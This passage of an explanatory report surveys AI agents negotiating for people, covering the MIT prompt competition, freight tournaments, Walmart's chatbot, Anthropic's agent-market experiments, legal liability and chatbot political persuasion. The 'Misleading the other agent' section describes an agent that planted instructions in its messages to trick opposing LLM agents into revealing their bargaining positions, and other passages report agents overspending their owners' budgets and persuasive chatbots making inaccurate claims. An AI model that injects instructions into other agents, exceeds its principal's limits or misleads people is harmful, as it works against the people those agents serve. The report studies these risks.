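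Haggling over the chair is distributive, meaning the two sides divide a fixed sum, here £30. Every extra pound for the seller comes from the buyer, but both lose if they fail to agree.

When there are several issues, the two sides can also increase the total gain to be shared between them. Suppose a landlord and a tenant have agreed on a one-year lease but not on the rent or the furniture. The rent could be anything from £1,000 to £1,100 a month, a difference of £1,200 over the year. The landlord wants to leave his furniture in the flat, because storing it would cost him £2,000. The tenant wants to bring her own, which she could store for £400. The table shows how much each gains compared with his or her least preferred terms.

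| Terms | Landlord's gain | Tenant's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues: £1,050, half of his furniture stays | 600 + 1,000 = £1,600 | 600 + 200 = £800 | £2,400 |
| Trade: £1,000, all of his furniture stays | 0 + 2,000 = £2,000 | 1,200 + 0 = £1,200 | £3,200 |
| Opposite trade: £1,100, flat empty | 1,200 + 0 = £1,200 | 0 + 400 = £400 | £1,600 |

If they split each issue down the middle, he pays £1,000 for storage and she pays £200. If he gives way on the rent and she gives way on the furniture, they pay only £400 for storage between them, and each ends up £400 better off. Negotiation researchers call such an exchange logrolling, and negotiations that allow it integrative. Logrolling can also make a deal possible when an even split would fail. If the tenant had another flat on offer that was worth £900 to her on the same scale, she would turn down the split but accept the trade.

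The landlord and tenant still have to divide the £3,200, since every £10 added to the monthly rent moves £120 a year from her to him. Being open is therefore risky. If he tells her that storage would cost him £2,000, they can find the trade, but she also learns how much he would give up to avoid that cost.

### The MIT competition

In February 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held an online competition to write the best prompt, or set of instructions, for a negotiating agent. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results and was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. The 278 participants came from more than 40 countries. About 31 per cent reported considerable or extensive experience of negotiating, and 19 per cent reported the same for computer science.

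Every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so any consistent difference between agents came from their prompts. The organisers told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base its behaviour on the participant's advice. They chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it was cheap and followed instructions closely.

In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. Participants saw how their agents had done and could revise their prompts. In the final, each of 197 agents negotiated with every other agent in both roles, for example as buyer and as seller. They negotiated a rental contract between landlord and tenant, an employment contract, and the price of a used chair. The two rounds included 180,098 negotiations. People set the goals beforehand and machines then decided on both sides, which is step 4 on the scale of delegation.

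Vaccaro and colleagues scored each agent on four measures:

- the value it claimed for itself, in dollars above its walk-away alternative for the chair and in points for the contracts;
- the value that the two sides created together, which could vary only in the contract negotiations;
- the impression it left on the other side, such as whether the process had seemed fair;
- the number of messages it needed.

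Agents reached a deal in 68 per cent of the chair negotiations, 69 per cent of the employment ones and 63 per cent of the rental ones. In the rental scenario, each side got 500 points without a deal and, judging by the averages, about 2,700 with one.

Another LLM, GPT-4.5, rated every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and separately for dominance, meaning how firmly the agent should press its own interests. In the rental scenario, an agent with a warmth score 50 points higher earned about 225 more points per negotiation, counting those that ended without a deal. When it reached a deal, it earned about 90 points less. But warmer agents reached more deals, and each extra deal brought roughly 2,200 points, which more than made up for slightly worse terms in the others. The employment scenario showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

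When dominant agents reached a deal, they claimed more of its value. A dominance score 50 points higher was associated with about $4 more on the chair and 28 points more in the employment contract, but with no clear difference in the rental contract. One entrant told its agent to win through ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, according to MIT Sloan, so it claimed little value. Another entrant told its agent to build rapport like a therapist, then use everything it had learned to get the best terms. That agent did well at reaching deals, claiming value and leaving a good impression.

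These average associations are weak, with warmth and dominance together explaining only about 1 per cent of the variation in points between negotiations. Participants also chose their own prompts, so people who thought of being warm may have written better prompts in other ways. An experiment that added warmth to randomly chosen prompts would show whether warmth itself affects the results.

The overall winner relied on preparation as well as manner. Its prompt told the agent to work out its goals, the importance of each issue, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities before each negotiation, and to keep these notes to itself. Negotiation teachers have long given the same advice, but few people would follow it in full before each of several hundred negotiations.

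### Misleading the other agent

One of the agents that claimed the most value sent messages containing instructions that misled other agents into revealing their bargaining positions. It could then use this information to press for terms they would accept.

People mislead one another in negotiations too. A buyer may pretend to dislike a chair he badly wants. Some tournaments reward this. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* calls for agents that hide their preferences, and scores them on both the deal and how well they deceive the opponent. But this kind of deception works by giving the other side a false belief about the chair or the buyer.

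An instruction planted in an opponent's message makes an agent act against its own principal. An LLM receives both its principal's orders and its opponent's messages as text, and its developers have trained it to follow instructions. It can therefore mistake a sentence from its opponent for an order from its principal. A human negotiator knows which side a message came from and, as Walsh points out in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, would probably recognise such a request as improper.

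The tactic put the agent in the bottom 12 per cent for the impression it left, which counted against it in the overall ranking. Such a penalty offers little protection in a single sale, where the cheating agent may never meet its victim again and the victim's owner may not find out. An owner could leave her walk-away point out of her agent's instructions, but the agent needs it to decide which offers to refuse. A separate program with hand-written rules could store the walk-away point and block any deal that violated it, though the agent might still reveal her other priorities.

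### The freight tournament

The MIT agents negotiated with one opponent at a time, whereas a haulage company has to compete for customers while it bargains with them. De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, simulated such a market with nine types of negotiator. Two followed hand-written rules, one tested its offers against random guesses about the other side's limit, and two calculated the offer with the best expected result. Another two imitated the better of that last pair, and the remaining two were trained by reinforcement learning.

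Every shipper bargained with every carrier at the same time over the price of moving goods by lorry, and each side had six turns. A matching procedure then paired them off, with shippers preferring the lowest agreed price and carriers the highest. An agreed price therefore didn't guarantee a job. Suppose three carriers have agreed on $1,500, $1,550 and $1,700 with every shipper. If there are three shippers, all three carriers get work, but if there are only two, the $1,700 carrier gets no work.

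All nine types competed on both sides in the balanced market. To make one side scarce, the researchers removed two of its nine negotiators, trying every possible pair. The table shows how often five of the carriers got a job and how far their average price was above the route's reference price, counting rounds without a job as zero.

| Carrier | Balanced | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
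| Reinforcement learning, trained without rivals | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
| Reinforcement learning, trained with rivals | 92%, $29 | 93%, $36 | 92%, $36 |
| Imitator that also learned when to accept | 79%, $99 | 84%, $112 | 62%, $65 |
| Calculator that tracks the opponent's offers | 80%, $84 | 91%, $114 | 69%, $64 |
| Simple rules | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

The reinforcement-learning carrier trained without rivals beat all eight others when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, it got a job in only 16 per cent of rounds. In the tournament it often lost agreed jobs to cheaper rivals. This had never happened in training, because it had bargained with one opponent at a time and earned its reward by agreeing a good price.

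Its earnings fell less sharply than its match rate. It made roughly $250 on each job it got, and its average of $41 still put it fifth out of nine. The carrier with simple rules got a job in more than nine rounds out of ten but lost money because it usually charged too little. A negotiator's share of deals is therefore a poor measure of its skill.

Training against rivals let the second reinforcement-learning carrier keep getting jobs in every market, but the carrier earned little from them. The researchers traced the low earnings to an input for how the program's other negotiations were going. The input had stayed at a neutral value throughout training, so the program never learned to use it. In one round they examined, the shipper's version of the program opened with an offer close to the most it could pay, and the carrier accepted at once.

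De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also entered nine LLMs with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each LLM played both roles against three of the specialised programs: the simple rules, the calculator that tracks offers, and the imitator that learned when to accept. The last two were the strongest. The LLMs lost 32 of 36 comparisons against them and won none, and the other four were inconclusive. The LLMs won four comparisons against the simple rules, but two of those wins came from LLMs that often failed to trade and so scored zero while the rule-following carrier lost money.

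The best LLM, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, earned a higher average profit as a shipper than any of the three programs, though the difference could be luck. A DeepSeek model of the same size got a job in only one of 40 rounds, mostly because it took too long to reply on the researchers' single workstation.

These LLMs were open models from 2024 and early 2025, each tested with a single prompt, and are far behind the leading models of 2026. GPT-4o-mini, which the MIT competition used, was a small model even at the time. The more recent *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* presents agents that their developers say outperform trained business graduates. The freight result suggests that a specialised program can beat a small LLM at haggling over one price, but it is weaker evidence that LLMs negotiate badly. The freight researchers also work for a company that develops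 automated freight negotiation, and their market used invented prices.

### Rankings depend on the field

An agent's rank in a tournament depends on which other agents enter. Suppose ten agents meet in pairs to divide £100. Two soft agents split it equally. A tough agent gets £70 against a soft one, and two tough agents fail to agree and get nothing.

| Entrants | Average for a tough agent | Average for a soft agent |
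|---|---|---|
| 2 tough, 8 soft | £62 | £46 |
| 8 tough, 2 soft | £16 | £32 |

A tough agent does well when the other agents are soft, but loses when they are tough too. After the preliminary round of the MIT competition, the participants who entered again made their prompts less warm and more dominant on average. If the next competition drew even tougher entries, warmth might work even better. If everyone copied the warm agents instead, a ruthless agent might do well.

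Results also depend on the agent's role and the rules of the negotiation. In the balanced freight market, the simple rules came last among carriers but second among shippers, although most of the differences between shippers were not significant. The International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run since 2010, and de Avila-Armenta and colleagues cite an analysis of four of its tournaments. It found that a strategy that neither learned nor modelled its opponent would have beaten the strongest entries, because the negotiations were too simple for more sophisticated strategies to help. Newer editions are harder. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026) report in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* that agents in 2025 had to handle several deals, or negotiate with many partners at once in a supply chain.

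The tournament winner is therefore a safe choice only if its future opponents resemble the other entrants. A weaker agent may still cost its owner little. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes simulated retail sales in which buyers with the weaker agent paid around 2 per cent more.

Organisers also set the payoffs, which have no real consequences for the agents. When the agents negotiating a rental failed to agree, each received 500 points and nobody had to look for another home. A real tenant with nowhere else to go might put up with a rude landlord. Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, accepts that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. The impressions were also simulated. In a separate check, the researchers had an LLM read transcripts of negotiations involving people and predict how those people had rated the negotiations. The predictions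 had a correlation of 0.58 with the actual ratings, so they explained about a third of the variation.

The MIT negotiations also ended when the two sides signed or walked away. After signing, a real landlord and tenant would have to deal with each other for a year, and a tenant who felt cheated over the rent could complain about every repair and leave when the lease ran out.

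## AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate for real people and firms

Nobody had to honour the terms that agents agreed in the negotiation tournaments, but some companies now let software negotiate binding contracts. MIT Sloan names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone, which use such software to negotiate with many suppliers, but gives no results for any of them.

### Software that deals with suppliers

Walmart managers and two academics described an early trial in a 2022 article in *Harvard Business Review*. Walmart had more than 100,000 suppliers, too many for its buyers to bargain with, so about a fifth of them signed standard terms. In 2021 its Canadian branch had a chatbot from Pactum, a company that makes negotiating software, negotiate some of these contracts. The chatbot bargained with the suppliers' employees over things that Walmart uses itself, such as shopping trolleys. Walmart's staff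 decided beforehand which terms the chatbot could trade, such as a longer notice period in return for a discount.

The chatbot reached agreement with 64 per cent of the suppliers, against a target of 20 per cent, and saved Walmart 1.5 per cent on average. When Walmart extended the system to other countries, the figures rose to 68 and 3 per cent. These are Walmart's own figures, and they compare the new terms with the old ones, so they don't show whether a human buyer would have done better. Some suppliers may also have agreed because they couldn't afford to lose Walmart, regardless of how well the chatbot argued.

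How the chatbot compares with a human buyer may matter little for small contracts. A saving of 1.5 per cent on a $20,000 contract is $300, which might not pay for the buyer's time. In such cases nobody was negotiating before, so the chatbot replaces a standard form.

### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) put agents on both sides of each deal, whereas Walmart's chatbot dealt with people. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting the employees.

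Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants didn't learn which until they had completed a survey. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

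The other three markets let the researchers compare what happened to the same item when different models handled it.

| Comparison | Deals used | Result for Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Selling an item, allowing for the buyer's model | 782 deals in all four markets | $2.68 more |
| Buying an item, allowing for the seller's model | The same 782 deals | $2.45 less |
| Selling an item, whatever the buyer's model | 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | $3.64 more |

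The average price was about $20, so the first two differences are 12 to 13 per cent of a typical deal. The $3.64 comes from a simpler comparison, which can combine the seller's advantage with the buyer's. Suppose Opus sells a lamp to a Haiku buyer in one market, and Haiku sells it to an Opus buyer in the other. If the two effects are additive, the prices will differ by $5.13, of which $2.68 is due to the seller and $2.45 to the buyer. If the buyer's model is the same in both markets, the gap will be only $2.68. An average over both kinds of case could easily be $3.64, though the simpler comparison also used a different set of items.

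People with Opus also completed about two more deals each, a large difference given that the average participant in the real market took part in between five and six.

Anthropic has thin evidence for its conclusion that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred Haiku's result. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would turn up about a third of the time. But with only 28 people, the true share preferring Opus could plausibly be anywhere from just over 40 to about 75 per cent. They were also comparing whole collections of goods, so someone who got the right bicycle may not have cared about a couple of dollars.

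Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being fair. The average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. These averages could hide unfair deals, because opposite complaints cancel out, as when ratings of 2 and 6 average 4.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and the effect largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for this. Prompts did matter in the MIT competition, where every agent ran on the same model.

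The participants were volunteers who worked together, and one told his agent that he wanted colleagues to think of him as nice. The sums were small, and nobody lost money by having Haiku as their agent, because no goods changed hands in the mixed markets. Anthropic ran the study and sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in finding that the more expensive one gets better deals.

Agents can do much worse when people try to exploit them. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small office shop and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

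### Swapping books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), published in September, is a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, told Claude what they liked to read in a chat of about five minutes, and sent an agent to trade with the others. The French technology site Clubic reports that 201 employees took part. Each also ranked ten books so that the researchers could check how well the agent had understood their tastes.

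The agents correctly predicted which of two books their owners would prefer in 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it means that an agent will often make its owner worse off by swapping a book for one it ranks higher. The company found that the agents' limited knowledge of their owners' preferences did more harm than poor trading.

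The researchers also reran the exchange dozens of times with different models and instructions. They told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to cooperate so that everyone left with a book. Clubic reports that the cooperative agents accepted a less preferred book twice as often. On a scale from 0 to 1, ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher than cooperative ones, while agents using Opus scored 0.12 higher than those using Haiku. But Clubic adds that the score relied on Claude's ranking of the books. It therefore measures how well agents got what they thought their owners wanted, and the owners may not have received the full advantage.

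### Unequal agents and expensive mistakes

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated a consumer market with nine models from three developers. The agents haggled over real products, from electronic devices to houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which an LLM had estimated. The buyer's agent had a budget and was told to pay as little as possible.

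When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the test, played both buyer and seller, the buyer got about 6 per cent off the retail price. Against DeepSeek-R1, weaker buyers paid only 1 to 2 per cent more than that, but weaker sellers received 7 to 14 per cent less. These sellers' profits must have fallen by a larger percentage, because the goods cost them the same. A dealer who buys a car for £16,000 and normally sells it for £20,000 loses half the profit if the price drops by 10 per cent. The averages depend heavily on the most expensive items, since a house costs hundreds of times as much as a phone.

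Some agents also spent more than their owners allowed. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model in the main test, did so in 12 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6 per cent, compared with less than 3 per cent for DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's newer ones. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price. Some budgets were below the wholesale cost, so the right decision was to walk away. A few agents instead kept asking for a discount after the seller had named a final price, until the 30-round limit ended the talks.

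A generous budget caused different mistakes. Some buyers' agents revealed how much they could spend and then accepted a price above retail. Average discounts were almost nine percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest. A shopper might therefore get a better price by giving her agent a limit below her real one, as the hotel did with its autobidder. But she would also miss some deals she would have liked.

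A payment system that blocks anything above the limit would prevent the first kind of mistake, but it wouldn't stop an agent with a £500 limit from paying £480 for something it could have had for £400. The newest models in the simulation date from spring 2025. Today's are probably better at arithmetic and at following orders, but some could still be better than others.

### Adviser, coach or delegate

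A person can also use an agent's help without giving it the final say. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three roles for the same LLM in a trading game, which 243 people played in groups of three. As an adviser, the LLM suggested a move that the player could accept or change. As a coach, it commented on the player's own proposal. As a delegate, it took the turn itself. Everyone played one game with each kind of help and could decline it on any turn.

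The players traded coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different people. Suppose a red chip is worth 20p to Ann and 50p to Ben, and a green one is worth 60p to Ann and 30p to Ben. If Ann gives Ben two red chips for two green ones, she gains 80p and he gains 40p. If she gives him six red for four green, she gains £1.20 and he gains £1.80. Both players gain more from the second trade, even though Ann gives up more chips than she gets.

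Of the participants, 44 per cent liked the adviser best and only 19 per cent preferred the delegate. Yet only the delegate significantly raised a group's total gains. The LLM's proposals created more value than people's own in all three roles: adviser, coach and delegate. But people with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored these proposals and went back to the kind of trade they would have made alone. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to caution and social norms.

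The delegates also raised the gains of people who weren't using one by 21.6 per cent, because those people received better offers. The evidence that delegates helped their own users is weaker, and the researchers call it only suggestive.

This game favoured delegation because the players' preferences were fixed numbers and the researchers had already shown that the LLM could outperform people at it. But an agent that buys books has to predict its owner's taste, so an owner who overrides it may be correcting a mistake. One of the researchers' suggestions, to let the agent act unless its owner vetoes the move within a set time, would suit both cases.

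### Cheaper deals, and more of them

The argument by Shahidi and colleagues that agents make deals cheaper goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. In 1937 he asked why firms exist if markets work so well, and answered that using a market has a cost, so a firm does for itself whatever would cost more to buy from others. Suppose a bakery spends £100 a week on its own delivery van. A courier would charge £85, but finding one, agreeing terms and checking the bills would cost another £20, so the bakery keeps the van. If an agent can do this work for £2, the bakery will hire the courier.

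Shahidi and colleagues use the term "Coasean singularity" for the point at which such costs become very small. Firms might then buy more of what they need instead of making it, and buyers would compare many more offers. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to choose agents by weighing the quality of the agents' decisions against the effort saved, and firms to compete to design agents and make money from them.

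An agent can lower the price a buyer pays by comparing more offers than she would. Suppose shops' prices for a printer are spread evenly between £80 and £100. If a buyer asks *n* shops, the lowest price will average £80 + £20/(*n* + 1), so the *n*th quote saves her £20/(*n*(*n* + 1)) on average. If each quote costs her £2 worth of time, she should ask two shops, and will pay £86.67 on average. If an agent can get each quote for 2p, it should ask 31 shops, and she will pay about £80.63 on average.

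But so many requests could cause congestion. Suppose each one takes 50p of a shop assistant's time. The shops then spend £15.50 answering this buyer instead of £1. She saves £3.38 on searching and £6.04 on the price, but the seller loses that £6.04, so buyer and shops together are £11.12 worse off. If the shops also have agents that answer each request for 2p, buyer and shops together are £3.76 better off. Cheap requests are therefore a problem mainly while answers remain expensive, and shops could protect themselves by charging for quotes or ignoring unknown agents.

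Sellers may also respond with their own agents. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist describes how Meta's Muse agent found her a cheaper internet plan, then offered to ring her provider and ask for the team that persuades customers to stay. Suppose the provider has 100 customers paying £30 a month, and gives £5 off to the ten who threaten to leave, at a cost of £50 a month. If everyone's agent rings, the discounts cost £500, and the provider might add £5 to the standard price to recover it. Customers with agents would then pay £30 again, and any customer without one would pay £35. The provider could also use software to work out who would really leave, and refuse the discount to everyone else.

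The prices in Project Deal suggest how such an arms race could leave both sides worse off. Switching from Haiku to Opus earned a seller $2.68 more and saved a buyer $2.45. If both switched and the effects added up, the price would rise by only 23 cents. If Opus cost $1 more per deal, each side would gain by upgrading, whatever the other did, but if both upgraded, the seller would end up 77 cents worse off than if neither had, and the buyer $1.23 worse off. The same thing happens in the game where two firms delegate their output decisions. A stronger model may still be worth paying for if it finds good deals that a weaker one would miss. Some of the Opus agents' extra deals may have been of this kind, but others may have been deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made.

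Some people can't afford the better agents. Clubic reports that OpenAI reserves its personal agents for subscribers to some of its paid plans, and that Meta charges for heavy use of Muse. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT competition, told the Financial Times that agents could give negotiating skill to people who have never been able to pay for it, but could also widen existing gaps if the rich get the best ones first. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much negotiating skill or help people have now. Someone who never haggles may gain from even a weak agent, as long as the shop doesn't have a much stronger one.

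In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a vast economy of AI agents to emerge unplanned and closely connected to the human economy. They warn that it could worsen inequality and spread economic shocks, and propose deliberately designing the agents' markets, including auctions that allocate resources fairly. Even in a fair auction, people with a less capable agent would be at a disadvantage if it misjudged what to bid for.

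### Who has to keep an agent's promise

Some law already covers ordinary contracts made by AI models, so Anthropic went too far when it wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for AI models that make deals for people "simply don't exist yet". Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger about C$800 because its website's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

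The law is less clear when an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose a man tells his agent to pay up to £500 for a sofa, and it agrees to £600 with a seller who had no way of knowing the limit. If the buyer has to pay, he loses money through a mistake he tried to prevent, but if he can cancel, sellers can't rely on deals made with any agent. When a human agent exceeds her authority, courts often hold the person she represents to the deal if his own conduct led the other side to believe she had it. Clubic cites the French Civil Code, which since 1804 has let one person give another a mandate to act in his name, and forbids the second to exceed it. But an AI agent is not a person, so it can't owe that duty or pay damages.

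Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (October 2026), which relied on people familiar with the company's thinking. Anthropic did not comment. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* reports that the company is also considering how often an agent should consult its user and how far it should trust other agents. An agent that asks before every concession saves its user little work, but without any consultation it may buy something the user already owns.

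Another idea is a digitally signed document that sets out the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. The sofa seller's agent could then check the buyer's limit before agreeing to £600. But if the document gives the limit as £500, the seller knows to ask for £500. The buyer could state a higher limit in the document and keep the real one private, though the agent might then overspend without breaking the published rule. As in the delegation game, a visible instruction can also act as a commitment, because a seller who believes the agent can't pay more than £400 has a reason to accept £400.

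A mandate does little for people harmed by the combined effect of many agents' deals. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. France's competition authority reported in July 2026 that several companies feared collusion if agents negotiated prices with one another. It called for open standards so that no dominant firm could write the rules alone.

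Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that Anthropic compares AI agents with human intermediaries in its report on the book exchange. American stockbrokers must look for the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Anthropic suggests that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

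## Elections and public decisions

Laws and election results bind everyone, including people who never chose the software that helped produce them, whereas a shopper can stop using an agent that bargains badly. Machine learning systems now help with three kinds of political work. The steps in the table run from a person deciding alone (step 1) to machines deciding on all sides (step 4).

| Task | What the software does | Who decides | Step |
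|---|---|---|---|
| Winning votes | Makes advertisements, exchanges messages with voters | Campaign staff choose the aims, and voters choose the winner | 2, or 3 where a chatbot answers voters unsupervised |
| Finding agreement | Drafts statements that a divided group might accept | Members of the group | 2 |
| Holding authority | Drafts laws, answers citizens' questions | Politicians and officials | 1 or 2 |

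### How far a conversation moves opinion

Political advertising realistically shifts the vote by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. In experiments, a conversation with an LLM has a larger effect, at least at first.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Its 76,977 British participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with one of 19 LLMs that argued for it, and rated it again. Opinions moved an average of 9.4 points towards the LLM's side, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved them 11.8 points. An older version was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word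 message. Between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

The LLMs persuaded people mainly by supplying facts or claims that appeared factual. When told to give plenty of evidence, they moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the issue around participants' moral values moved opinion less than simply telling the LLMs to be persuasive, and giving them personal details about the participant added only about 0.4 points.

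The more persuasive set-ups were also less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 per cent under other instructions to 62 per cent when it was told to give evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods may result from making so many claims. When the researchers told one LLM to invent facts, its accuracy fell further but it became no more persuasive.

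In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' support for candidates. Before the American election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, they randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Among about 2,300 Americans, support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained after a month. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, and likely Harris voters moved 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. In Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but those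 arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 points will still vote for Trump, so a three-point shift doesn't mean that three voters in a hundred change sides.

### Against trained persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how persuasive LLMs and people were in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The debaters who took part had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. The table gives each group's persuasive effect compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

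| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | LLMs' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the LLMs and see what an LLM would have written at any point in their own conversations. The debaters made more factual claims afterwards, but the LLMs still led by 4.1 points.

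When the researchers held the LLMs to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the LLMs lost that lead and only tied with the coached debaters. They made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Normally, an LLM wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. This suggests that the result may not carry over to speech. A canvasser who talks at 150 words a minute says nearly 240 words in 95 seconds, so she might close much of the gap.

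Participants were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that the other side had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of false claims in the conversation.

In a further test, Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average gift by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p.

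Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants in the opinion experiments to rate the same statements again, typically ten months after the conversation. The LLMs' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also made another donation request after four and a half months and found no lasting effect from either the LLMs or the human persuaders.

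### A voter's attention

Unlike paid participants, voters have not agreed to read the messages and can ignore them. The opinion conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes. If a campaign texted 100,000 people and 1 per cent of them talked for that long, an immediate effect of 12.9 points on those who talked would average 0.13 points across everyone texted. The effect that remained after ten months would average 0.02 points.

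Vargiu and Nai point out that real voters also meet many competing messages and can avoid sources they dislike. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election experiments knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, which may not be true of voters. The chatbot still influenced them, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Repeated conversations might also sustain an effect, but none of these experiments tested that.

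### The American midterms of November 2026

Campaigns used AI heavily in the 2026 midterm elections, mostly to make advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made advertisements in the whole 2024 cycle. By early September 2026 it had counted 164 of them, with just under $80 million spent (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By 11 October there were 220, with $137 million spent, and more than 70 per cent carried no disclaimer (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). The final estimate of spending was at least $187 million. All these figures are probably too low, because the project relied on news reports, disclaimers and what its staff could spot.

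More than 90 per cent of the $187 million supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). The headline's claim that the advertisements didn't sway voters is based on strategists' opinions. Losing candidates might have lost by more without the advertisements, and a president's party usually does badly in midterms. To measure the effect, someone would have to show the advertisements in randomly chosen places and compare the votes there with votes elsewhere.

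The midterms are an even weaker test of the persuasion experiments, because those experiments tested conversations, not videos such as one showing an opponent in ancient Greek armour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for two-way text conversations, but there is no good estimate of how many votes these conversations changed.

Voters also consulted chatbots on their own initiative. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center they had used one for information about the 2026 election. In the chatbot logs that researchers examined, most political questions were about facts, such as the date of the election, and few were about whom to vote for. In another study, chatbots correctly answered about 92 to 95 per cent of questions about when,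 where and how to vote, but were less accurate in Spanish. If the errors were independent, a voter who asked five such questions would have a 66 to 77 per cent chance of getting only correct answers.

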